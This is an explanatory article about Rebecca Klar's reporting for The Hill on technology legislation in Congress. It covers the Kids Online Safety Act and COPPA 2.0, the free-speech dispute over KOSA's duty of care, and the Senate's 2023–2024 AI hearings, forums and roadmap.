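# Rebecca Klar's reporting on AI and online safety legislation in Congress

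## Rebecca Klar's career and how she covered Congress

Rebecca Klar is an American journalist who covered technology policy for The Hill, a Washington political news outlet, from October 2020 to July 2024. When she started, Congress was debating the market power of the largest technology companies, data privacy and false information on social media. By the time she left, members of both parties had also drafted bills on children's online safety and generative AI. Klar wrote as a news reporter, and the opinions in her articles are those of the lawmakers, academics, executives and campaigners she quoted.

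### Career

Klar comes from Nassau County, on Long Island, New York. She graduated from Binghamton University in 2017 with a degree in English and a concentration in rhetoric. Her early work included a column in the student paper, Pipe Dream (Ahmed, 2020, *The Hill taps Klar to cover tech policy*). She first reported for Blank Slate Media, a publisher of community newspapers in Nassau County, where she covered politics, crime and schools. She then became the city reporter at The York Dispatch, a daily in York, Pennsylvania, where she covered city government and economic development, according to her portfolio site.

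Klar joined The Hill's breaking news desk in 2019 and moved to its technology team in October 2020. She had already written a few technology stories, including one in February 2020 on Amazon and Sony pulling out of a European trade show over the coronavirus. On the technology team, she also wrote the outlet's Technology newsletter, a news digest, with Ines Kagubare. Julia Shapero, who came to the newsletter later, now describes herself as its author in her staff biography.

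In July 2024 Klar left for Bloomberg Law, a legal news service, to cover workplace issues and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work (Roush, 2024, *Bloomberg Law hires Klar to cover EEOC*). Her reporting there also touched on AI. In August 2025 Klar (2025) posted on Bluesky about her report on hiring software, from résumé screeners to personality tests, that can put autistic applicants at a disadvantage and may breach disability law. She was still at Bloomberg Law in April 2026, when she reported remarks by the commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, in Bloomberg Tax's *EEOC Chair Says Jewish Worker Info Needed to Probe Antisemitism* (2026). Rebecca Kern is a different reporter, who covered children's online safety and privacy for outlets including Politico before joining The Capitol Forum, according to its staff biography,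 *Rebecca Kern*.

### The beat before generative AI

Much of Klar's earlier technology reporting covered what happened on social media platforms and who owned them more than it covered legislation. The articles she chose for her portfolio show the range of this work. When the rapper Ye agreed to buy Parler, a social media app popular on the political right, she wrote that the purchase might do little for the floundering company. She focused on how several billionaires, including Elon Musk, were acquiring or funding social networks and could together shape online debate to suit their politics. After the 2022 attack at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's home, she reported on research into the online abuse of women who run for office, which tends to be more personal and sexual than the abuse of male candidates. Another article described traffickers who posed as volunteers in online groups where Ukrainian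 refugees were looking for housing.

Covering TikTok led Klar to report more closely on Congress. Lawmakers of both parties worried about the video app's risk to national security, since its owner, ByteDance, is based in Beijing, and about the data it collects on users, including what they do outside the app. In an article on the mounting pressure, Klar reported that some members, such as Republicans Josh Hawley in the Senate and Ken Buck in the House, wanted a legal ban, while others asked the dominant app stores to drop TikTok, which would not have required a law.

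The American Innovation and Choice Online Act was the most prominent bill of the period in antitrust, the law that protects competition. Its sponsors wanted to stop the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. It would bar an online marketplace, for example, from pushing its own brand up the search results to a rival seller's disadvantage. Verdict, a business technology site, treated the Senate Judiciary Committee's January 2022 approval of the bill as a milestone. The full Senate never voted on it. In June 2026, *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither*, a Reason opinion piece against the measure, reported that a bipartisan group had just reintroduced it.

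Klar often covered both new bills and the enforcement of existing laws against the same companies. In September 2023, she reported on the lawsuit that the Federal Trade Commission and 17 states brought against Amazon over its treatment of shoppers and outside sellers. The commission sued under existing antitrust law, so it did not need Congress to pass a new bill.

### How a bill moves through Congress

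After a member introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, it goes to a committee with authority over the subject. Most bills get no further. If the committee is interested, it may hold a hearing, where witnesses testify and answer members' questions, but the committee doesn't change or vote on the bill there. It does that at a markup, a meeting where committee members propose amendments and then vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

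In March 2024, a House committee held a hearing and a markup on the same day for a bill to make ByteDance sell TikTok or face a ban. Markups usually come weeks or months after hearings, if at all. Klar told her followers that the hearing was under way, that the markup was due that afternoon, and that critics of earlier bans already saw the same free speech problems in this bill. It became law unusually quickly, the following month, as part of a larger foreign aid package.

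A bill that gets through committee goes to the floor, where the whole chamber votes. In the Senate, the majority leader largely controls which bills get floor time. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, because a minority can otherwise block a vote by keeping debate open, which is called a filibuster. That is why Klar paid attention to the count when the Kids Online Safety Act reached 62 co-sponsors. The other chamber must then pass the identical text before the president can sign or veto it. Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that hasn't completed this process by the end expires. Its sponsors then have to reintroduce it and return to the committee stage.

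One measure Klar covered went through this cycle twice. In June 2023, Klar and Kagubare (2023) reported in the newsletter that the Senate Judiciary Committee had just approved the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would let news publishers bargain jointly with large platforms over payment. Three well-known Republicans, Chuck Grassley, Lindsey Graham and Ted Cruz, joined nearly all the Democrats in supporting it, while Republican opponents argued that it would encourage companies to censor conservatives. The committee had also approved the proposal with votes from both parties in the previous Congress, but the Senate let it lapse without a floor vote. On this record, bipartisan committee approval is a poor predictor of whether a bill will become law, even if it sounds like momentum in a news story.

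Even if a bill passes, it may leave unclear what happens to existing state laws. Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. The Constitution gives federal law priority where the two conflict, and Congress can specify in a statute how much state law it means to displace. If a state requires labels on political advertisements made with AI, for example, a federal statute with a broad preemption clause could void that requirement even if Congress set no equally strict rule. If Congress instead set a minimum standard, the state could keep its requirement. Companies tend to want one national rule rather than fifty state rules, while critics usually object that a weak federal law would then take away stronger state protections. The same dispute complicated the federal privacy bills.

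### "The AI arms race is on. Are regulators ready?"

Klar's article under this title appeared in mid-February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. KOIN, a television station in Portland, Oregon, also carried it. Two announcements the week before prompted the article. Google presented Bard, a rival to ChatGPT, and a day later Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, said it would build generative AI into its search engine Bing. By one outside estimate, Bing drew 31.7 million visits the day after Microsoft's announcement, 15 percent more than its daily average over the previous six months. There was no AI bill to report on yet, and Klar found few rules to protect the public from these products.

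The risk she documented best was false information, which the industry had begun to call hallucination. Her example came from Google's own demonstration of Bard, in which the chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken such a picture in 2004. Nathalie Maréchal of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, said that only an expert, or someone who checked separately, would notice such a mistake.

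Search engines had always turned up wrong information, but Rayid Ghani, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Klar that chatbots make the problem worse because their answers don't show where each claim comes from, as a page of links does. Microsoft and Google seemed to be planning a partial remedy that would let users hover over a passage to see its source. ChatGPT had nothing similar at the time. Maréchal warned that people could also use these tools to deliberately produce plausible disinformation cheaply and in quantity, and that social media companies' detection systems, which run largely on AI, might be less able to catch it.

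Klar's opening sentence also lists biased results and the harvesting of personal data, but she wrote much less about these. She gave no example of a biased answer, and she covered data collection mainly through Maréchal's case for a general privacy law, of the kind that had failed in Congress the year before. Maréchal addressed an obvious objection, that a law would come too late because companies had already trained their models on people's data. She replied that companies make their money from data on recent behavior, so limits on new collection would still matter.

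Klar reviewed what regulators had done so far. The White House had issued a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops technical standards, had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Both were voluntary. The Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau were working on narrower measures for their own fields. Ghani doubted that policymakers understood the technology well enough to go further, and he said they had not yet decided whether to regulate the process or its output. Rules on process would govern how a company builds and tests a system before release, while rules on output would hold the company responsible for the results, whatever method it used.

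Without binding rules, the companies were following their own. Microsoft cited an internal standard based on six principles, among them fairness and transparency, and its executives warned Washington against regulation that might slow innovation. The industry argued that it could move fast with some safeguards in place and add others along the way. Microsoft's executives also argued that competitors in China might not slow down just because American companies had to. Maréchal called this a "nonsense argument" that played on xenophobia, and said that innovation is not good in itself if it delivers a new way to harm people. Her reply did not address how close China was. The article's only evidence on that point is Microsoft's own ranking, which put its partnership with OpenAI first, with Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence close behind. Klar rightly attributed the ranking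 to Microsoft, since the company had an interest in the answer.

The article has two gaps. Klar asked whether regulators were ready but quoted no regulators or members of Congress. The closest she came was confirmation from Senate aides that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner. She also wrote about AI-specific guidance, which was indeed mostly voluntary, but said little about general laws that already applied. In April 2023, four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, jointly declared that existing civil rights and consumer protection law covers automated systems. The Hill's later article on those four bodies, *Here’s how Washington is racing to get a grasp on AI technology*, links back to Klar's piece for the wider picture, and the two are best read together.

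### News reports and newsletter items

Klar mostly wrote news reports under her own name, and the "arms race" article is a long example. The shorter ones usually cover a single event, such as a new bill, a lawsuit or a study. One reported a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of adult TikTok users in the United States produce 98 percent of the videos that US adults post there. Her reports on legislation tend to open with what a bill would do. Prowly's *Rebecca Klar*, an entry in a media database, includes the opening of one, on a new Senate bill that, if enacted, would give journalists and artists control over the use of their work to train AI.

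In February 2023, on the day of a Senate hearing about children and social media, Klar and Kagubare's newsletter *Are regulators prepared for AI arms race?* led with a condensed version of Klar's article. It kept the Bing figures, the telescope mistake and Ghani's doubts, but left out Maréchal, China, the privacy bill and both voluntary frameworks. Those cuts removed nearly everything about what the government had done. The newsletter also attributed to "key companies" a warning that Klar had attributed to Microsoft's executives.

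Short summaries of other stories followed the lead. They covered the hearing, after which senators pledged to act; a resignation at the Federal Trade Commission; and an AI system that had flown a fighter-type jet for more than 17 hours. None of these items has a byline. *Hillicon Valley*, an older newsletter at The Hill, was also written by a team, and in 2019 Beavers, Miller and colleagues introduced themselves at the top of it as separate cybersecurity and technology desks.

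For this reason, a newsletter item is weak evidence of who did the reporting. In July 2023, Klar and Kagubare (2023) opened an edition with an item on a classified AI briefing for senators and sent readers to TheHill.com for the full story. Their names at the top show that they wrote the newsletter, but the full story may be by Klar, Kagubare or a colleague who did not work on the newsletter, and its byline should show which. Copies on other sites can lack a byline. KOIN's copy of the "arms race" article has none, but Klar's portfolio confirms that she wrote it.

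## The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, is a Senate bill that would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the bill. The Senate passed it 91-3 in July 2024, together with a children's privacy bill called COPPA 2.0, but the House did not take it up. The sponsors have since revived KOSA, but it had not become law by mid-November 2026.

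### What the two bills would do

KOSA's central provision is a duty of care, which would legally require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms when designing their services. The harms in the February 2024 text included specific mental health conditions, compulsive use, sexual exploitation, violence and bullying, according to the news site The 19th (2024). The list also included predatory marketing and the promotion of narcotics, alcohol, gambling and tobacco. A company would breach the duty if it failed to take reasonable care over a feature whose effects it could foresee, not just because a child came to harm while using its app. For example, a company might breach the duty if its app sent a 13-year-old notifications all night.

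Other parts of the bill set fixed rules that apply whether or not anyone can show harm. CT Mirror (2026), a Connecticut news site, reported that children and parents could switch off infinite scroll and autoplay, tighten privacy settings and opt out of algorithmic recommendations. Platforms would have to give minors the most protective settings by default. The 2024 text would also require platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of the risks to minors. The rules would cover social media, online games, messaging apps and video streaming.

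Under the 2024 text, only the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the duty of care. State attorneys general could sue over the safeguards and what companies disclose about their practices.

COPPA 2.0 regulates data rather than design. It would extend the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which protects children under 13, to teenagers under 17. The bill's text in the Congressional Record (2026) would ban advertising aimed at minors based on personal data, but companies could still match advertisements to the pages where they appear. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat and the bill's lead sponsor, said it would also stop platforms from collecting data they do not need and let families erase the data that platforms hold on a minor. Parents would give consent for children under 13, and teenagers would give their own.

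### From the Facebook disclosures to the Senate floor

Klar had been on the technology team for about a year when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, testified to Congress in October 2021 about the company's internal documents. The documents showed that Facebook had put profit ahead of young users' mental well-being, according to ABC News' *Senators introduce bill to limit harmful effects of social media* (2022). Blackburn and Blumenthal, who led a Senate consumer protection subcommittee, held five hearings on social media and children. They introduced KOSA on February 16, 2022, as Blackburn's office announced in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Introduce Comprehensive Kids’ Online Safety Legislation* (2022).

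The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 28-0 that July. It never reached a floor vote and expired with that Congress. No version of KOSA was pending when Klar and Kagubare's February 2023 newsletter noted senators' pledges to act after a hearing on children and social media. The sponsors reintroduced it in May, and the committee approved it again in July, along with COPPA 2.0, though Axios (2023) reported that several members wanted more work on KOSA first. They were worried about LGBTQ+ groups' warnings that the bill would damage online communities young people rely on.

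On January 31, 2024, the chief executives of Meta, TikTok, Snap, Discord and X testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Prompted by senators, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Evan Spiegel of Snap apologized to parents in the room whose children had been harmed on their platforms. Blumenthal asked each executive whether they supported KOSA, and only the heads of Snap and X said yes, according to CT Mirror (2024). Microsoft and Nintendo of America also endorsed the bill.

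Two weeks later the sponsors published a revised text and announced 62 co-sponsors, including the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Blackburn's office, in *Growing Momentum For The Kids Online Safety Act* (2024), gave the figure as 64, apparently because it counted Blackburn and Blumenthal as well as the 62 senators it listed. Either number was enough to overcome a filibuster, but not for the Senate's fastest route, unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, were still blocking that route in mid-July, as Communications Daily reported in *Wyden and Paul Maintain Roadblock Against Schumer on Kids’ Bill* (2024), so Schumer had to use floor time.

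### The newsletter of July 30, 2024

Klar and Shapero's newsletter for The Hill on the day of the vote, *Kids' online safety bills easily pass in Senate*, was among Klar's last work for the outlet. It reported the 91-3 result, explained both bills in a paragraph and named Wyden, Paul and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, as the three senators who voted no. It credited the vote to years of pressure from campaigners, including parents who had lost children to cyberbullying and other online harms.

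The newsletter quoted two people, both supporters. Blumenthal had told the Senate that KOSA was "a product design bill" and compared it to older safety rules, such as those that require carmakers to fit seat belts and toymakers to warn about small parts. President Biden urged the House to send him the legislation and said that the growing use of AI made it more urgent. Klar and Shapero covered the opponents in one sentence at the end, writing that some industry and advocacy groups, which they did not name, feared censorship or the loss of minors' access to information on subjects such as gender identity and reproductive health.

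The three senators did not all vote no for the same reasons. Paul objected on free speech grounds. According to KSL's *Romney in favor, Lee against landmark protections for kids online*, Lee thought the bill did too little to protect children from pornography, and the Senate had not voted on his amendment to make adult sites check users' ages. Wyden's position had been softening, and an aide had said two weeks earlier that the bill was moving in the right direction.

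The newsletter linked to a longer report, The Hill's *Senate passes long-awaited bills to boost online safety, privacy for kids*, which shares most of its wording but gives opponents more space. The report quotes NetChoice, a technology trade group; the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU); and Fight for the Future, a digital rights group whose director, Evan Greer, said the bill would make children less safe. It also quotes the Center for Democracy and Technology and notes that technology companies are among that group's largest funders. The funding is relevant, but it does not explain why small LGBTQ+ groups in the states opposed the bill. The report adds that seven national LGBTQ+ organizations had dropped their opposition in February, which is the best evidence in either piece that the sponsors had answered some of the criticism.

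Both pieces were rightly cautious about the House. The newsletter noted that time was running out before the election. The longer report said that a House committee had scheduled a markup of its own version of KOSA in June, then canceled it because Republican leaders objected to a separate privacy bill on the same agenda.

The newsletter reported Blumenthal's statement that KOSA does not block content. A few paragraphs later, Klar and Shapero wrote that the duty of care would cover harm from "content promoting" eating disorders, suicide and other dangers. That is a natural way to describe the listed harms, but it also reflects the critics' argument that the duty would apply to content.

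### Can a duty about design leave lawful speech alone?

The bill's definition of a design feature includes personalized recommendation systems, which choose the posts a user sees. Critics argue that if a teenager becomes depressed after weeks of recommended posts, it is hard to explain what was wrong with the design without discussing the posts. Sarah Philips of Fight for the Future told The 19th that information about gun violence or climate change could make a young person anxious or depressed, yet few people would want to keep it from them. She expected politicians to make the same claim about abortion and medical care for transgender teenagers.

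On this view, the law could suppress content without the government ever bringing a case, because a company that faces legal risk for showing a post, and none for hiding it, will tend to hide it. Critics cite FOSTA-SESTA, a 2018 law that removed platforms' legal immunity for content linked to sex trafficking. Platforms responded by banning much more than trafficking, and Philips said they took down sex education material. The comparison is fair but inexact, since FOSTA-SESTA targeted a category of content and KOSA targets features.

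The fear that officials would abuse the duty also had some basis. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said it wanted to use bills like KOSA to restrict transgender content online. Blackburn brought up the bill in an interview in which she also spoke of protecting children from "the transgender in this culture." Her office later said the two remarks were unconnected.

The sponsors reply that KOSA is "content neutral," meaning it applies the same way regardless of a post's content. Blumenthal has said neither the Federal Trade Commission nor the states could sue over content or speech. Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, is a further safeguard. The 19th reported that a court should quickly dismiss an attempt to use KOSA to take down content. But companies have to decide what to do before any court rules, and Philips's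 main worry was how they would act, regardless of the law's wording.

By February 2024 the sponsors had changed the text a good deal in response to these objections:

- Earlier versions could have applied to anything a platform hosted. The new text tied the duty to design features and gave examples: recommendation systems, nudges, notifications, in-game purchases and filters that alter a person's appearance.
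- State attorneys general lost the power to enforce the duty of care, which had worried groups in states that were already restricting transgender care.
- The list of harms had once taken in every disorder in the American psychiatric manual, including gender dysphoria, the diagnosis that often gives transgender people access to care. The 2024 version named specific conditions.
- The word "narcotics" replaced "illegal drugs," which some states might have stretched to cover puberty blockers and hormones.

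The seven national groups, including GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, wrote that these changes "significantly mitigate" the risk of misuse, but they did not endorse the bill. More than 20 other LGBTQ+ groups stayed opposed, as did the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Fight for the Future welcomed the narrower enforcement, but the sponsors had not met its request to limit the duty to "content-neutral design choices." In May 2024 opponents wrote to Congress again, in a letter that Fight for the Future published as *LGBTQ, reproductive, civil rights groups tell Congress to take their concerns* (2024).

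Whether the duty becomes a duty to remove speech seems to depend on the feature and the harm. A regulator can judge whether autoplay, late-night notifications or in-game purchases lead to compulsive use without knowing what the content is about. Blumenthal's comparison to seat belts works for these features, because a seat belt protects passengers whatever they are discussing. The comparison fails when the feature is a recommendation system and the harm is an eating disorder. A company could respond by showing teenagers fewer posts on the same theme, but somebody would first have to decide which posts belong to the theme, and posts from a support group for people recovering from anorexia might look much like posts that encourage it.

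The February 2024 changes reduced the risk to lawful speech and made it harder for state officials to exploit the bill. Some risk remains because recommendation systems and mental health conditions both stayed in the text. The Federal Trade Commission is not a permanent protection, because its priorities can change with the administration. No one knows how much speech would disappear, since KOSA has never been in force and both sides are arguing from comparisons.

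### The House bill and the Senate's action in 2026

After the July 2024 vote, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he was willing to look at the legislation but did not commit to a vote, Good Morning America reported. The House never took it up, and KOSA expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced it in 2025 as S. 1748, which had to start again in committee.

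The House wrote its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act. Its version of KOSA replaces the duty of care with a requirement that platforms have "reasonable policies" to address certain harms, including threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs and alcohol. The list is shorter than the Senate's and omits depression and eating disorders, the harms that are hardest to separate from speech. The package also calls for parental controls on games, messaging and AI chatbots.

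A House committee approved the package in March 2026 with only Republican votes. In June its chair, Brett Guthrie, reached a compromise with the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, who said the new text would let states pass stricter laws, including ones with a duty of care. The House passed the package 267-117 on June 29, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The Senate bill of 2024 also allowed stronger state protections, so preemption of state law is not the main obstacle between the chambers.

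Removing the duty of care did not win over the free speech groups. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said the House bill would still give officials unprecedented power over the internet. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that, to avoid liability, platforms would have to work out which users are teenagers and would end up asking for identity documents or face scans. His colleague McKinney (2026), in *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, urged the Senate to reject the package. Other critics thought the package far too weak. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, said it would shield companies that are already defending themselves in court over harm to children. Blackburn and Blumenthal called it "a pale imitation" of accountability.

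The full Senate has passed COPPA 2.0 but not KOSA in this Congress, so accounts of it "passing" children's safety legislation in 2026 can be confusing. It passed COPPA 2.0 by unanimous consent on March 5, as Mollenkamp reported in *Kids online safety bills move forward from Senate, House panel*. On August 5, the Commerce Committee approved an amended KOSA (S. 1748) by voice vote, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. By then the bill had 75 co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). The statement from Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026), uses the word "passage" for the committee vote, which only made the bill available for a floor vote.

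Blumenthal tried to pass KOSA in the full Senate by unanimous consent on September 30, but Paul objected. Paul said that good intentions do not make good laws and that the duty of care would stifle protected speech, according to *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt* (Ibrahim, 2026), an opinion piece supporting him. He had opened his *Floor Speech* of July 25, 2024, in nearly the same words. With 75 co-sponsors, KOSA almost certainly has the votes to overcome his opposition, but only if Senate leaders give it floor time, as Schumer did in 2024.

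Even then, the House would have to agree. Members of each chamber call the duty of care a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Some supporters of online safety legislation have turned to the annual defense policy bill, but the measure in the Senate's draft is a different one, by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin. It would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. When the report appeared on November 17, KOSA was still waiting for a Senate floor vote, and neither the KIDS Act nor COPPA 2.0 had cleared the second chamber. All three will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

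## The Senate's attempt to write AI law in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to build bipartisan support for a federal AI law. Senators heard from technology executives, intelligence officials and academics in hearings, briefings and nine closed forums. In May 2024, Schumer's working group published a policy roadmap that left committees to draft the bills. Congress had not passed a general AI safety law by late 2026. The Hill's Technology newsletter covered each step, mostly under Klar's byline.

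### Sam Altman's testimony

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified on May 16, 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. Three months earlier, Klar's "arms race" article had quoted executives at Microsoft, an OpenAI backer, warning against regulation that might slow innovation, but Altman asked for regulation. He said that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" AI systems (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). His main proposal was a US or global agency that would license the most powerful systems, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Chief Testifies Before Congress, Calls for New Agency*.

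A licensing scheme requires companies to get official permission before going ahead, so the government can step in before anyone is harmed. Altman wanted this for future models. He told senators that existing models did not need it, VentureBeat reported, and he expected only a few companies to be able to build the most advanced ones. He thought this was partly good because regulators would have fewer companies to watch. Licensing would also suit OpenAI, since licenses tend to protect their holders from new competitors.

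Pillsbury, a law firm, listed Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators who supported a new agency. Some at the hearing also called for an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

In its newsletter item on the hearing, The Hill reported a second option, a federal private right of action that would let individuals sue companies over harm from AI. Unlike a license, it would normally apply only after someone had been harmed, and that person would have to show that the company was responsible. But it would not depend on an agency having the money or the will to act. Congress could adopt both. The item did not specify the agency's powers or the harms people could sue over, and senators had not settled either point.

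According to the item, no clear path to regulation had emerged, and senators asked more about AI in general than about what OpenAI was doing. Blumenthal still thought a bill could come that session and said there was "a lot of momentum." O'Brien saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping new rules.

### Schumer's framework

Schumer presented his plan on June 21, 2023, in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Klar, in *Schumer unveils AI roadmap, forum series*, described it as having two prongs, a policy framework and a series of expert forums. She named the framework's five pillars but did not explain them. The text that Senate Democrats published gives more detail:

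- Security covers national security and the economic security of workers who might lose their jobs to AI.
- Accountability covers misinformation, bias, copyright and liability for harm.
- Foundations refers to democratic values, including the protection of elections.
- Explainability concerns what AI companies should have to tell the government and the public about their systems.
- Innovation means keeping the United States in the lead.

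Schumer called innovation "our North Star," and Klar rightly gave the remark prominence, because it showed that he would put innovation first if his goals conflicted. The framework listed subjects for legislation but did not specify what any company would have to do, or whether a new agency, the courts or existing regulators would enforce the rules.

Axios (2023) reported that Schumer planned the forums because he thought ordinary congressional hearings were too slow and the wrong format for AI. Committee chairs would still have to propose the bills. According to the IAPP, Schumer said Congress was "starting from scratch" and that the work would take longer than days or weeks, "but we won't take years."

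### The classified briefing

Senators received their first classified briefing on AI on July 11, 2023, in a secure room at the Capitol. The day before, Klar and Kagubare reported in *Senate to receive classified briefing on AI* that the speakers would include Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence; Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary; and Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser. Schumer wanted them to explain how the government was using AI for national security and what its adversaries were doing with it.

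In the next day's newsletter, Klar and Kagubare wrote that senators left the briefing more worried about AI but with "no clear battle lines" over legislation. The newsletter also covered a White House meeting where Vice President Kamala Harris and civil rights and consumer groups discussed AI scams aimed at older people and discrimination by hiring software.

*Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing*, The Hill's full report, which has no byline, shows how far apart the senators were. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said the Senate needed to legislate but that he did not yet see a bipartisan consensus on how. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, wanted people to be able to tell when political material was AI-generated, but doubted that Congress could control many other uses. Marco Rubio, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, said he did not know enough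 about AI to say what Congress would be regulating. He also said that if the United States banned a capability, some other country would develop it anyway.

Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat in Schumer's working group, said the subject did not feel particularly partisan. The two parties had similar worries but differed more on remedies. Rubio and two other Republicans, Mike Lee and Markwayne Mullin, were more cautious about regulation than Coons. Schumer was undeterred and said after the briefing that comprehensive legislation would take months, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings* (2023).

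### The September hearings

On September 8, 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, released their own framework, which was much more specific than Schumer's. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that it proposed a licensing system run by an independent oversight body. Companies that developed sophisticated models, or models used in high-risk situations, would have to register. The framework also included private rights of action (Akin Gump, *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework*, 2023), so it adopted both options from the Altman hearing. Blumenthal called it the first tough and comprehensive blueprint for enforceable protections and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year.

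That day, Klar's *Senate to take on AI rules* previewed a crowded week. The Commerce Committee and Blumenthal's subcommittee had scheduled AI hearings for the same time on September 12. The Commerce hearing was about transparency. Blumenthal's subcommittee would hear from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president; William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

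Klar mentioned the Blumenthal-Hawley framework twice but did not say what was in it. This omission was significant because the framework was the main subject of the subcommittee hearing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023). Her readers learned that the plan was bipartisan, but not that it included licensing. The hearings left the Senate with two separate efforts. Blumenthal and Hawley had settled on a model of regulation, while Schumer was still gathering advice.

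### The AI Insight Forums

Schumer held the first forum on September 13. By Schumer's count, more than 60 senators came to hear a 22-person panel that included Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Meta. The Hill reported in its newsletter that everyone in the room raised a hand when asked whether the government should regulate AI. But the participants did not agree on how to regulate it or which agency should be responsible.

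The show of hands, which got a lot of attention, was weak evidence of agreement because people who wanted mandatory licenses and people who wanted a few light rules could both raise their hands. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for instance, committed himself to very little when he told senators that Congress should "support innovation and safeguards."

Hawley and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, told reporters it was wrong to let technology billionaires discuss regulation with senators in private, according to Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (2023). Hawley called the forum "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age," Fortune (2023) reported. The Hill's newsletter item did not include these objections.

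Schumer defended the forums by saying they would prepare the committees to legislate, not replace them. Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) reports that he compared the plan to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidized American chipmaking. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said the forum was already speeding up the committee's work. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group later said that AI did not fit neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction. These are good reasons to hold joint meetings for all senators, but they do not explain why the public could not watch.

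The complaint about the guest list fits the first forum better than the whole series. All six guests whom Klar named in her preview were current or former technology executives. Civil rights and labor leaders also attended, Fortune (2023) reported, but they got less attention. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that more than 150 experts from industry, universities and civil society took part across the nine forums.

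Senators also disagreed about timing. Cantwell thought Congress could pass AI legislation within the next year. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican in Schumer's working group, warned that Congress was not ready. Schumer said that the European Union had moved too fast with its AI Act and was having to pull back.

At the second forum, in late October, the clearest agreement was about money. Klar and Shapero reported in *Schumer touts bipartisan support for AI regulation* that Schumer called $32 billion the minimum figure discussed and said even the Republicans in the room agreed. He also claimed a consensus that government should lead on regulation, but the newsletter item has no example of a rule both parties supported. The next forum was to cover the workforce and "high impact" uses of AI in areas such as finance and health care, including whether built-in biases were affecting people.

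### The roadmap of May 2024

Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, published their roadmap on May 15, 2024. It led that day's newsletter, Klar and Shapero's *What's included in Schumer's AI roadmap*. The lead item, which The Hill also published on its site, said the roadmap encouraged at least $32 billion for AI innovation outside defense but was "light on calls for specific regulations." The four senators asked for enforcement of existing laws and encouraged committees to consider new ones.

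The newsletter item described the money as "$32 billion in funding by 2026," a level the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed. The law firm Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024) made clear that this meant $32 billion a year. The two versions are compatible if annual spending was to reach that level by 2026, but a reader of the newsletter could easily have taken the figure for a one-time sum.

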